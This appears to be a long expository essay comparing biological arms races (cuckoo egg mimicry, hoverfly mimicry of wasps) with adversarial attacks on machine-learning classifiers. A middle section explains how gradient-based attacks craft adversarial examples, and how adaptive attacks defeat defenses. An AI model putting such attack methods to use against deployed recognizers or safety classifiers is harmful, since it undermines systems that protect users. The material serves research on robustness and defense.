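# Coevolutionary arms races and the adversarial robustness of learned recognizers

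## Arms races in nature and attacks on learned recognizers

A coevolutionary arms race is a contest in which two lineages, usually an attacker and its victim, each evolve in response to changes in the other. Many of these contests depend on recognition. A bird that eats insects has to tell a stinging wasp from a harmless fly with the same stripes, and a nesting bird has to tell its own eggs from a cuckoo's. The fly and the cuckoo benefit when the bird makes a mistake. Machines face a similar problem, which computer scientists have studied since the early 2000s. People build inputs to fool spam filters, malware detectors and image-sorting neural networks. Both the birds and these programs are recognizers, meaning systems that sort inputs into kinds and act on the result.

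Attackers have broken most published defenses for machine recognizers soon after they appeared, and people in the field often call this an arms race. Biologists have used the phrase for longer and apply it to several different processes, some of which stop.

### The evolutionary arms race

Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the classic account of evolutionary arms races in 1979, in *Arms races between and within species*. An adaptation in one lineage, such as sharper eyesight in a predator, changes the selection on another lineage, which evolves a counter-adaptation that changes the selection on the first. This may lead to runaway escalation. Queller and Strassmann (2018), in *Evolutionary Conflict*, define an arms race more narrowly, as faster adaptive evolution in both parties caused specifically by their conflict. They use the term "joint phenotype" for a trait or outcome that both parties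 can affect, such as the chance that a cheetah catches an impala. The parties are in conflict when they gain by pushing it in opposite directions. Between a recognizer and its deceivers, the joint phenotype is the recognizer's error rate.

The two sides need not be evenly matched. In an image Dawkins adapted from Aesop, the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so a fox that loses the chase may still breed. Dawkins and Krebs inferred that selection should act more strongly on the prey, which should therefore stay ahead, other things being equal. They called this the life-dinner principle.

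The inference went without a formal test until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, wrote it down as equations. In their first model each of N_y predators attacks at a rate a, picking its target at random from N_x prey, and a share p of the attacks succeeds. Prey die at a background rate μ_x plus apN_y/N_x, the rate at which predators kill them. Predators die at a background rate μ_y plus b/(ap), where b measures how badly hunger hurts them. If fitness is expected lifespan, a small improvement in p matters more to the prey than to the predator only when

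b < (ap)² · (N_y/N_x) · (μ_y/μ_x).

The life-dinner idea appears here as the requirement that b be small, meaning that a predator loses little by failing. But the threshold shrinks as prey become more numerous. With ten prey to each predator, it is a tenth of its value at equal numbers. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so any one rabbit seldom meets a fox. Dawkins named this opposing effect the rare-enemy principle in 1982, and in the models it easily reverses the life-dinner prediction. Which side adapts faster therefore depends on how often encounters happen as well as on how much each side loses in one.

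In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams argued that mathematical models of predator and prey do not, in general, support the arms race analogy. The analogy supposes that better hunting leads to better escape, which in turn leads to better hunting. McLean and colleagues repeat one of Abrams's reasons for doubt: prey with better defenses may become more numerous, so predators meet more of them, and the extra meetings can make up for the extra failures. Predators are then under little selection pressure to improve. In one later family of models, where the capture rate is the product of a predator trait and a prey trait, prey in stable systems always evolve better escape when predators improve, but predators respond only briefly to a change in the prey. Showing that one animal eats another is therefore not enough to establish an arms race, because each must also be shown to evolve in response to the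 other.

### Disguise and the advantage of rarity

A Batesian mimic is a harmless animal that gains protection by resembling a defended species, called the model. For example, an edible butterfly may look like a toxic one. Predators that eat the model learn to avoid its pattern, so they avoid the mimic too. This protection weakens as mimics multiply, because a larger share of the prey with that pattern is edible. Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026), in *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, cite a classic demonstration in which starlings hunted mealworms, some of them dipped in bitter quinine. Almost all the undipped "mimics" survived when they were scarce, but a smaller proportion survived as their share rose.

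Crypsis is camouflage that makes an animal hard to detect against its background. The animal may match the background's colors, have bold markings that break up its outline, or be darker on the side that faces the light, which cancels the shading that reveals a solid body. Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, distinguish crypsis from masquerade, in which the predator detects the animal but misclassifies it as something like a twig or a stone. Predators can counter both, for example with keener senses or a search image, which is a temporary rise in attention to one kind of prey.

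Search images are one source of negative frequency-dependent selection, which favors a form because it is rare. A predator searching for the common form overlooks the rare one, which then multiplies until it is common itself. Selection in Batesian mimicry also favors rarity, but it depends on the ratio of mimics to the model species rather than of one prey form to another.

Let q be the frequency of form A in a population that also contains form B. Christie and McNickle (2023) explain in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* that the two forms can persist together only if each out-reproduces the other when rare. Their fitness curves then cross at some frequency q*, and a population that drifts away from q* tends to return to it. If one form is fitter at every frequency, it takes over, and becoming rare does not save the other. When enemies need some generations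 to catch up with whatever is common, they keep attacking the formerly common form after it has declined. Queller and Strassmann note that the frequencies can then oscillate instead of settling at q*.

### Four outcomes

Dawkins and Krebs listed several possible outcomes of an arms race. One lineage may drive the other extinct. One may reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a mutual local optimum, as Dawkins and Krebs thought flowers and bees had done. Or the race may cycle continually without reaching a stable end. Another possibility, beyond their list, is escalation that never stops.

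One side in an arms race may win or give up. In the extreme case, one side goes extinct. In a milder case, the victim stops resisting because resistance does it more harm than good.

The contest may reach what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which the error rate stays constant. The recognizer still makes mistakes, but a warier bird would go hungry because it refused good food, and the deceiver would lose more than it gained from a better disguise.

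Coevolution may run in *recurring cycles*, in which enemies adapt to the common form and make it rarer, then adapt to its replacement, until the old form is advantageous again. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, add that escalation can turn into cycling when weapons and defenses grow until the burden of maintaining them outweighs their benefit, and then shrink.

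Coevolution may also take the form of *open-ended escalation*, in which both sides keep changing and never return to an earlier state. In the simplest case, they change along a single scale, such as speed or the strength of a poison. Brockhurst and colleagues also describe a "chase", in which victims evolve away from their exploiters in any of many dimensions and the exploiters follow. Nothing has to get bigger or stronger in a chase. With enough dimensions, a chase need not retrace its path, so it also counts as open-ended escalation unless it starts to repeat itself.

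A stable endpoint is a state in which neither side gains by changing. A win or surrender qualifies, and so does a balance; cycles and open-ended escalation do not. The error rate alone cannot settle which of these one is looking at. In their second model McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both species evolve, with the faster animal winning each encounter. In many cases the gap between the two average speeds settled down, and the predators' success rate then stayed at some intermediate value while both species went on getting faster. Somebody who recorded only the success rate would have reported a balance. Yet an animal of either species still stood to gain from a bit more speed, so this was an escalation with a constant error rate. (The model leaves out the costs of speed, which in nature might well have halted it.)

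### How an attack on a classifier works

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns a label f(x). Let y be the correct label. An adversarial example is a second input x′ for which

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps x′ within a small distance ε of the original, and the second requires that the classifier get it wrong. Researchers often measure the distance as the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit for images is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person looking at the altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat. The definition depends on the working assumption, described in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. For other inputs, the size of the change may not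 matter. Someone who disguises a malicious program can rewrite as much of it as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

To find such an input, the attacker usually borrows the machinery that trained the network. Training relies on a loss function, a number that is high when the network's answer is bad. The training program works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's internal weights, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks the same question about the pixels. If pixel 1 became slightly brighter, would the loss go up or down, and how steeply? The list of answers for all the pixels is the gradient. The attacker moves each pixel a little in whichever direction raises the loss, trims any change that has gone beyond ε, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats, perhaps a thousand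 times. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the procedure as a formula, which for the largest-change measure comes to

x_{i+1} = Proj( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) ).

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the image, α the step size, and Proj the trimming. Steps too small to see can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. A color image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by α in the direction that raises the loss increases it by roughly α times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. A lineage of mimics has no gradient to follow and evolves by producing variants, some of which predators eat.

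### What the attacker knows

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker wants, knows, and may change. A threat model specifies these in advance. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense because without one, either no experiment could refute the claim that the defense works or any experiment could. Results obtained under different threat models are not comparable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, since making a system fail in any way is a different goal from making it do one specific thing.

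An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Assuming white-box access follows Kerckhoffs' principle, long held by security engineers, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The assumption is also practical, because a defense that survives a white-box attacker should survive a black-box one, while the reverse does not follow.

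An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it targets, whereas a static attack is fixed before the defense exists. The difference matters because a defense can stop an attack without removing the errors the attack exploits. Some defenses leave the network with a flat or jagged gradient, which stalls the step-by-step search for images that fool it, even though those images are still as close to the originals as before. An attacker who understands this can switch to a different loss function or estimate the slopes from the network's outputs on many slightly different inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard success against static attacks as necessary but nearly worthless as evidence of robustness.

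Random testing cannot replace deliberate attacks. A system that fails on one input in a billion has a better than 99.9 percent chance of passing a million random trials, but an attacker searches for that input. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried. This figure is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it.

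### Which outcome does machine robustness resemble?

Some writers already regard the contest between attackers and defenders as open-ended escalation. *Metis AI* (2026) describes adversarial settings as "a non-convergent arms race where every solution reshapes the problem". *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) observes that researchers often see even effective defenses as temporary responses in a continuing contest. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic because a decade of work has left even the "toy" problem of small, bounded changes to an image largely unsolved, and the field has moved on to language models, where researchers almost never set a limit like ε on what the attacker may type.

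However, a long list of broken defenses is compatible with more than one of the four outcomes. If each defense forced attackers to invent something new, and each new attack led to a defense that was harder to break, that would be an escalation. If the defenses never worked and attackers kept breaking them with tools they already had, then attackers have been winning all along and there has been no race in the biologists' sense. In a cycle, old attacks would start working again once defenders stopped guarding against them. In a balance, robust accuracy should level off short of perfect and stay there when people who know the defense attack it afresh, with neither side able to do better without giving up more than it is willing to.

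## Cuckoo eggs and the hosts that reject them

Brood parasites, such as cuckoos, leave their young for another species to raise. A female cuckoo lays in the nest of another bird, called the host, and usually removes one of the host's eggs. A host that accepts the cuckoo's egg often loses most or all of its own brood. Many hosts therefore throw out eggs that look unlike their own, and many cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble the host's. The host is both the recognizer and the model species, so its lineage can evolve sharper discrimination, different eggs, or both. A bird that hunts insects, by contrast, can't change a wasp's stripes to make them harder for flies to copy.

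### A nearly perfect copy

The African cuckoo specializes on one host, the fork-tailed drongo. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) found cuckoo eggs in 17.3 percent of 196 drongo nests in southern Zambia. The true rate is probably higher, since drongos may have thrown out other cuckoo eggs before the researchers checked the nests. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range, and the researchers occasionally overlooked one until it hatched.

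People see color differently from birds, so the team measured the eggs with instruments. A spectrophotometer recorded how much light each shell reflected at wavelengths from 300 to 700 nanometers, a range that includes ultraviolet. From this they calculated how strongly the shell would stimulate each type of cone cell in a bird's eye. They used the peafowl's eye as a stand-in for the drongo's because both birds have violet-sensitive vision. They expressed the difference between two colors in "just noticeable differences", and a bird should not be able to tell them apart when the value is below 1. The average cuckoo egg differed from the average drongo egg by 0.12 in color and 0.56 in lightness.

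To compare the patterns, the team photographed the eggs and used software to measure how much of the shell the markings covered, where they were concentrated, and their size, number and contrast. Only coverage differed reliably between the species. It was slightly higher on cuckoo eggs, probably because a larger share of them are blotched. A statistical procedure that classified eggs by species from their measurements was right for 65.0 percent of cuckoo eggs and 67.1 percent of drongo eggs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A similar procedure correctly identified 87.2 percent of the eggs of the cuckoo finch, a less accurate African mimic.

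The researchers then tested the drongos themselves. In each of 114 nests they swapped one egg for an egg from another drongo's nest, which stood in for a cuckoo's, and watched for four days. Where possible they chose an egg that resembled the host's own, because they estimated that drongos would have accepted only about 10 of 114 randomly chosen eggs. That would have been too few to show how different an egg must be before the birds reject it. Even with the closer matches, the drongos rejected 76 eggs and accepted 38.

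No single feature reliably gave the foreign egg away. The best predictor was a combined distance, which treats each egg as a point in a space with one dimension for each of five pattern measurements. If the host's egg has measurements h₁ to h₅ and the foreign egg e₁ to e₅, the distance is

d = √[(h₁ − e₁)² + … + (h₅ − e₅)²].

A large difference in any one measurement makes d large, so the telltale feature can vary from nest to nest. Adding color did not improve the prediction.

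Lund and colleagues fitted a curve that converts d into a probability of rejection. They then drew a real cuckoo egg and a real drongo egg at random, calculated d, read off the probability, and repeated this 1,000 times. The simulated drongos rejected 93.7 percent of the cuckoo eggs. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rejection rate would fall to 35.9 percent. Most of the drongos' success therefore depends on variation between eggs rather than on any flaw in the average cuckoo egg.

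The 93.7 percent rejection rate for cuckoo eggs is predicted rather than observed. It rests on a sample of 28 cuckoo eggs and a curve that accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the drongos' responses. Lund and colleagues warn against reading the exact value too closely, but they are more confident in the contrast with 35.9 percent because both figures come from the same cuckoos and the same curve.

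### Egg signatures

Each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life, and different females lay different types. Biologists call this individual appearance an egg signature. A drongo can compare a suspicious egg with her own, which is more useful than knowing what drongo eggs look like in general. Like a cryptographic key, her signature can protect her even if cuckoos have evolved copies of every type of drongo egg, because each cuckoo lays only one type.

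Suppose that hosts lay k types of egg in equal numbers, and that each host accepts only eggs of her own type. If cuckoos can't choose nests that suit their eggs, each cuckoo egg is accepted with probability 1/k, so hosts with ten types accept only a tenth of the cuckoo eggs, while hosts with one type accept them all. Cuckoos can't improve on this by laying a mix of types. If a share q₁ of them lay type 1, a share q₂ type 2, and so on, their overall success rate is q₁/k + q₂/k + …, which is still 1/k because the shares add up to one.

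Now suppose type A becomes more common, so that 40 percent of hosts lay it and 20 percent lay each of B, C and D. A cuckoo that lays A eggs succeeds in 40 percent of nests, twice as often as any other cuckoo. If the four cuckoo types start equally common and daughters lay the same type as their mothers, A cuckoos make up 40 percent of the next generation. A host that lays A eggs then accepts 40 percent of the cuckoo eggs she receives, while a B host accepts 20 percent and a host with a new, fifth type accepts none. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, and it makes type A rarer among hosts.

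A cuckoos increase as long as A hosts make up more than a quarter of the population, so they are most common when A hosts fall back to a quarter. A hosts therefore keep declining past that point, until A cuckoos have become rare too.

The zitting cisticola, a small warbler, comes close to following the simple rule. Its eggs are blue or white, with pale or dark speckles or blotches. No eggs have dark blotches, which leaves six types. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped eggs in 90 nests. The cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own, and accepted 35 of 38 that did not. If the six types were equally common and the birds followed the rule exactly, they would accept one parasitic egg in six, or 16.7 percent. The researchers' simulation, which used real eggs of the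 cuckoo finch, a parasite of this species, gave 15.2 percent.

Drongo eggs do not fall into such distinct types, so nobody can count k for them. But the predicted acceptance rate of 6.3 percent is about what sixteen equally common types would give.

### Consistency and difference

For eggs to be a good signature, a female's own eggs should look alike, so that a foreign egg stands out and she doesn't mistake an odd one of her own for a cuckoo's. They should also look different from other females' eggs, so that a cuckoo's egg seldom resembles any particular clutch. Biologists long expected hosts under pressure from parasites to evolve both traits, but the evidence was mixed.

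Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, studied how much eggs varied within and between clutches, using 806 clutches from 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Eggs can differ between females because each trait varies widely or because the traits combine unpredictably. If blue eggs always had large spots and white eggs always had small ones, parasites would have only two types to copy, but if color and spot size varied independently, there would be four. Species that parasites currently exploit had less predictable combinations than other species, but they had neither wider variation in each trait nor more consistent clutches. Among the exploited species, those with less predictable combinations tended to have less consistent clutches.

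Caves and colleagues suggest that a host whose eggs are hard to match gains little from making its clutch more uniform, because it rarely meets a good copy. The evidence is fragile, since the contrast between exploited and unexploited species disappeared when the researchers left out two unusual species. Clutches also became less uniform as variation in individual traits increased, in species with and without parasites. This may have more to do with how birds deposit pigment on eggshells than with cuckoos.

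A host can also compensate for a weak signature by being more sensitive to differences between eggs. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared two hosts of the cuckoo finch in Zambia. The tawny-flanked prinia lays some of the most variable eggs of any bird, in white, blue, red and olive, and rejects only eggs that look fairly different from its own. The red-faced cisticola's eggs vary much less, but it rejects eggs over smaller differences. Simulations based on egg swaps predicted that prinias would reject 49 percent of cuckoo finch eggs and cisticolas 52 percent, so neither strategy was clearly better.

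Later experiments by Dixit and colleagues led to a different estimate for prinias, about 65 percent. The drongo figure comes from the same kind of simulation and could be off by a similar amount.

### Forty years of prinia eggs

Finding out whether hosts and parasites are still changing requires eggs from more than one period. John Colebrook-Robjent collected prinia and cuckoo finch eggs in southern Zambia from 1969 to 2002. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, compared his eggs, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s, with eggs from 2007 to 2009. Both species' eggs had become more diverse. After correction for the larger recent samples, they filled nearly four times the former volume of bird color space, a map of colors based on the responses of the bird's cone cells. Olive eggs had become much more common among prinias,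 and the most common color among cuckoo finch eggs had changed from red to blue.

The collection also allowed a time-shift test, which compares one side with past, present or future versions of its opponent. Spottiswoode and Stevens could not present eggs to prinias from the 1980s, so they compared egg colors. Old prinia eggs were closer in color to old cuckoo finch eggs than to recent ones. If cuckoo finches had only become better mimics, their recent eggs should have matched old prinia eggs at least as well. Recent prinia eggs were likewise closer to recent cuckoo finch eggs than to old ones, but the difference was small and usually not significant when the researchers equalized the sample sizes. Recent cuckoo finch eggs also varied more in color, so more of them differed greatly from any given old egg, which may account for part of the first result.

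Spottiswoode and Stevens doubt that the colors can keep spreading. The cuckoo finch's lineage split from its nearest relatives about 20 million years ago, and at the recent pace the eggs would soon reach the limits of what birds can see. They propose that the colors oscillate instead. They found no eggs of average color in either period. As host eggs move away from the average color and parasite eggs follow, few parasites remain that can match average-colored eggs, so laying them could become advantageous to hosts again.

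This explanation is speculative, and the record comes from one district with no parasite-free population for comparison. Old eggshells can also fade, but the collector kept the shells in the dark, and fading would not turn a population of red eggs into blue ones.

Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured the complexity of the markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex markings than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias are more likely to reject an egg whose complexity differs from that of their own. Between 1970–2002 and 2012–2020, complexity rose by about 16 percent across the two species, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 32 percent. Cuckoo finch markings evolved toward those of the prinias, but prinia markings became more complex at a similar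 rate, so the mimicry did not detectably improve. A statistical procedure using only complexity correctly identified 72 percent of the early eggs and 70 percent of the later ones.

Inheritance may give the prinias an advantage. Cuckoo finches inherit the appearance of their eggs only from their mothers, according to *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race*. A daughter's eggs therefore mimic the same host species as her mother's, even if her father grew up in another species' nest. But inheriting egg appearance this way prevents the reshuffling of both parents' genes that helps produce new egg types. This reshuffling still occurs in prinias, and *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* suggests this difference as one reason that cuckoo finch egg patterns remain simpler.

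### The cost of rejecting one's own eggs

In six of the 114 drongo experiments, a drongo ejected one of its own eggs, and in four of those six it left the foreign egg in the nest. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* describes how a bird whose own eggs vary will reject some of them if it applies a strict rule and accept cuckoo eggs if it applies a lax one.

A simple calculation shows when rejection is worth the risk. Let P be the share of nests that receive a cuckoo egg, s the chance that the host ejects the right one, and c the number of eggs she lays. Let r be the average number of her own eggs that she wrongly ejects from a nest without a cuckoo. If the cuckoo removes one egg and its chick would destroy the rest of the brood, rejection pays when

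P · s · (c − 1) > (1 − P) · r.

If a host has a clutch of four and a 90 percent chance of ejecting the right egg, rejection benefits the host when cuckoos visit 17 percent of nests, even if it wrongly ejects one of its own eggs in every two nests. When cuckoos visit 1 percent of nests, the benefit disappears once the host wrongly ejects about one egg in every 37 nests. So as cuckoos become scarce, selection should favor more tolerant hosts, which makes it easier for the remaining cuckoos to survive.

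Researchers disagree about how often hosts make these mistakes. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* reports that hosts damaged or ejected their own eggs in 5.6 percent of 323 blackbird nests and 4.1 percent of 121 song thrush nests. It also reports possible mistakes in 2.9 percent of blackbird control nests and 6.9 percent of song thrush control nests. But *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* states that most studies find no such losses, and that only mistakes in nests without a parasite would select against egg recognition. Zitting cisticolas seem to make few such mistakes. A female's eggs all belong to one type, so she can reject other types without endangering her own. Dixit and colleagues saw only one mistaken rejection in 90 experiments.

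How much fitness a host loses by rejecting eggs affects how the contest can end. If it loses a lot, a host that has got rid of its parasite should gradually lose the defense, and the parasite can return. If it loses nothing, the host can keep the defense indefinitely and the parasite stays out. Observations of hosts without parasites partly support both outcomes, since egg signatures seem to decay sooner than the habit of rejecting eggs. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* describes one such population, which kept rejecting foreign eggs although the variation in its own eggs had changed. Caves and colleagues cite two studies of introduced populations in which, within 100 to 200 years, each female's eggs became less consistent and different females' eggs became harder to tell apart.

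### How cuckoos persist

If an African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year and drongos reject 93.7 percent of them, 1.26 eggs remain. Only 20.2 percent of drongo nests at the Zambian site survive predators and other hazards, which leaves 0.25 fledglings a year. By a similar calculation, a common cuckoo, the species found in Europe, produces 5.4 a year. Lund and colleagues assume that an African cuckoo lives eight or nine years, so a female would produce about two fledglings in her lifetime. These would replace her and her mate only if both fledglings survived to breed.

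Yet African cuckoos are fairly common. They may live longer than the researchers assumed, or drongos may accept more eggs than the simulation predicts. Lund and colleagues also suggest that the site's drongos are unusually well defended against cuckoos, and that cuckoos keep arriving from places where drongos are easier to fool.

Other parasites succeed without closely copying each host's eggs. Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels*, studied a cuckoo that uses three hosts in Bangladesh. Its largest eggs were in the nests of long-tailed shrikes, which lay the smallest eggs of the three. Two of the hosts put little pressure on the koel to evolve mimicry because they rarely reject foreign eggs. In an earlier experiment with artificial eggs, common mynas rejected none and house crows 9.1 percent. Shrikes rejected 75 percent, but they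 are the koel's most recent host, and mimicry may not have had time to evolve. Diederik cuckoos, which parasitize African weavers, lay mimetic eggs, but Caves, Stevens and Spottiswoode (2017), in *Does coevolution with a shared parasite drive hosts to partition their defences*, found that these match the eggs of the cuckoo's own host no better than those of other weavers. The weavers' eggs overlap so much in appearance that one kind of cuckoo egg can go undetected in several species' nests.

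### Which outcome the eggs show

Spottiswoode and Stevens think the rattling cisticola is probably a former host that defeated the cuckoo finch at the Zambian site. The cisticola rejects foreign eggs and lays moderately variable ones. Cuckoo finches parasitize it elsewhere in Africa, but they found no cuckoo finch egg in 211 breeding records at the site.

Drongos have the advantage, but cuckoos still lay in at least a sixth of their nests. The drongos' high rejection rate could be part of a lasting balance or one phase of a cycle, and no one has published a record of drongo eggs over time that would show which.

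Recurring cycles are the most likely of the four outcomes for egg signatures in general, because the range of possible colors is limited and old types should eventually become useful again. The prinia record shows the colors spreading, as expected if rare types have an advantage. The rise in pattern complexity looks more like open-ended escalation so far, although it too must have a limit. Cuckoo finch eggs changed from mostly red to mostly blue within about 40 years, but the record doesn't show red becoming common again, which a cycle would require.

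## Hoverflies that imitate wasps imperfectly

Hoverflies are harmless, but many have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp or the furry coat of a bee. A few species are hard to tell from a wasp at a glance, but most are given away by their shorter antennae, lack of a narrow waist, and different way of flying. The common European species *Helophilus pendulus* even has stripes that run lengthwise. These species resemble wasps far less closely than the African cuckoo's egg resembles its host's.

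Even a rough likeness to a wasp protects a fly, which shows that these flies are mimics. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* (Chittka and Osorio, 2007) describes a 1935 study in which Mostler gave bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and their imitators to laboratory-reared birds. The birds attacked them all eagerly at first, then learned to refuse them, and after an encounter with a wasp they avoided even fairly crude imitations. But a bird that learned to tell the flies from wasps would gain a supply of safe food, and its hunting should then favor flies with a closer likeness. Biologists have long asked why so many hoverflies remain imperfect mimics.

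### When a bird should attack

Suppose a bird sees a striped insect and can't be sure what it is. Let p be the probability that the insect is harmless, b the value of a meal and c the cost of a sting. An attack brings in p·b on average and costs (1 − p)·c, so it pays only if

p·b > (1 − p)·c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c).

If b is 1 and c is 10, the bird should attack only when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If an insect is 85 percent likely to be a fly, the expected gain from food is 0.85 and the expected harm from stings is 1.5, so the bird should leave it alone. A fly can therefore survive even when the bird correctly judges that it is probably a fly.

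This rule comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. The same trade-off applies to a spam filter if losing a real message is worse than letting junk through.

The probability p depends on numbers as well as looks. Let f be the share of hoverflies that look like the insect in view, w the share of wasps that do, and n the number of hoverflies per wasp. The odds that the insect is harmless are n·f/w, and the bird should attack when

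n · f/w > c/b.

Suppose a bird loses ten times as much by attacking a wasp as it gains by eating a hoverfly (c/b = 10). If the two insects are equally common, the bird should attack an insect only if its appearance is more than ten times as common among hoverflies as among wasps (f/w > 10). If hoverflies outnumber wasps by twenty to one, the bird should attack even an exact copy of a wasp, whose appearance is equally common in both groups (f/w = 1).

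Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a signal detection model to work out how the protection of a mimic changes with its resemblance. An example with invented numbers shows the main effect. Suppose the bird's impression of an insect is a single number, which averages 0 for wasps and d for hoverflies and varies around each average with a standard deviation of 1. If the two are equally common, the bird should attack when its impression exceeds

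ln(c/b)/d + d/2.

Suppose c/b is 10 again and the hoverflies are two units from the wasps. The bird attacks 44 percent of the hoverflies it sees. It would attack a mutant one unit closer to the wasps only 12 percent of the time, so the mutant form spreads. Once all the hoverflies are one unit away, the bird becomes warier and attacks fewer than 4 percent of them. An exact copy of a wasp would now reduce its risk by only about three percentage points. If c/b were 2, the bird would attack 42 percent of the hoverflies at one unit and 12 percent of exact copies, so a better disguise would still help a lot.

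Sherratt found that selection for a closer resemblance nearly disappears beyond a certain point if the model species is harmful to attack, or if the mimic is rare or makes a poor meal. Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, objects to a similar argument on the grounds that even weak selection should eventually perfect the copy unless something opposes it. That opposition might come from the resources needed to produce the colors, or from a conflict with another use of the pattern, such as controlling body temperature. When selection for accuracy is weak, a small disadvantage of this kind is enough to stop further improvement.

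### Evidence that costs and numbers matter

Gilbert describes an experiment in which Lindström and colleagues fed birds mealworms, some of which they had made slightly or highly distasteful. The birds could tell the edible mimics from the bad mealworms, but they did not do so when the bad ones were highly distasteful, whatever the proportions. When the bad ones were only slightly distasteful, the birds discriminated if bad mealworms were common but not if they were rare.

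In *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013) reviewed eleven explanations for imperfect mimicry and concluded that weakened selection had the most support. In the southeastern United States, the harmless scarlet kingsnake imitates the venomous coral snake, and its mimicry is more precise where coral snakes are scarcer. The attack rule predicts this, because a predator there has less reason to avoid a snake it is unsure about. Larger hoverflies, which make bigger meals, also tend to be better mimics.

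The same evidence counts against an explanation based on kinship. If the model species is rare and only mildly unpleasant, a population of perfect mimics would encourage predators to attack everything with that pattern. Poorer mimics draw attacks onto themselves and spare their better-disguised relatives, which could keep mimicry from improving among close kin. But this explanation predicts poor mimicry where the model species is rare, and several studies have found the opposite.

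### Insects from a 3D printer

Testing whether a mimic better than any living hoverfly would be even safer requires artificial insects, which Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles and built a three-dimensional digital image of each. They then used software to blend the shape, color, pattern and size of a fly with those of the common wasp, and printed the results as colored plastic replicas.

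The team made three series of insects that ended at the same wasp. One began with an ordinary fly, one with a moderately good mimic, and one with a very good mimic. Each series had intermediate forms 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way to the wasp. To the human eye, the best of these intermediate forms looked considerably more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

The predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge, England. After the birds learned to flip the lids off small dishes to reach mealworms, the researchers glued a printed insect to each lid. Dishes with the ordinary fly held a mealworm, while those with the wasp were empty. On the first day the birds showed no preference. After three weeks of training, 88 percent of the first 15 lids they opened at each feeder had flies on them.

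Taylor and colleagues next put out 49 dishes at a time. Seventeen carried wasps and held no food, ten carried the familiar fly, and 22 carried the other forms. Every dish with a fly or a mimic held a mealworm. They measured an insect's protection by how late the birds opened its dish, and counted unopened dishes as last.

From the start, the birds tended to open the least wasp-like forms first. They improved for about ten days, and by then could tell every mimic from the wasp. Forms that were 75 percent wasp-like were better protected than those at 50 percent or below, but the birds still opened them well before the wasps. Against these birds, even a mimic better than any real hoverfly would be safer if it looked more like a wasp.

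The birds also connected the plastic insects with real ones. In a separate test, the team replaced half the printed insects with dead flies and wasps. The tits went to the printed flies first and the real flies next, and they left both kinds of wasp until last.

A tit that opened a wasp dish wasn't stung and lost only a moment, in which another bird might take a mealworm. With c this close to zero, a bird following the attack rule would open almost any dish that might hold food, and would only have to decide which to open first. The insects also sat still, side by side, and the same forms appeared for five weeks. The experiment therefore shows how well great tits can discriminate under good conditions, rather than which insects they would refuse if a mistake meant a sting. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a bird that avoids poor mimics in the wild may lack the motivation to tell them from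 wasps, rather than the ability.

The sample was also small. The test data came from only three feeders. Ten tagged birds visited more than 80 times each, and an unknown number of untagged birds also visited.

### What birds notice

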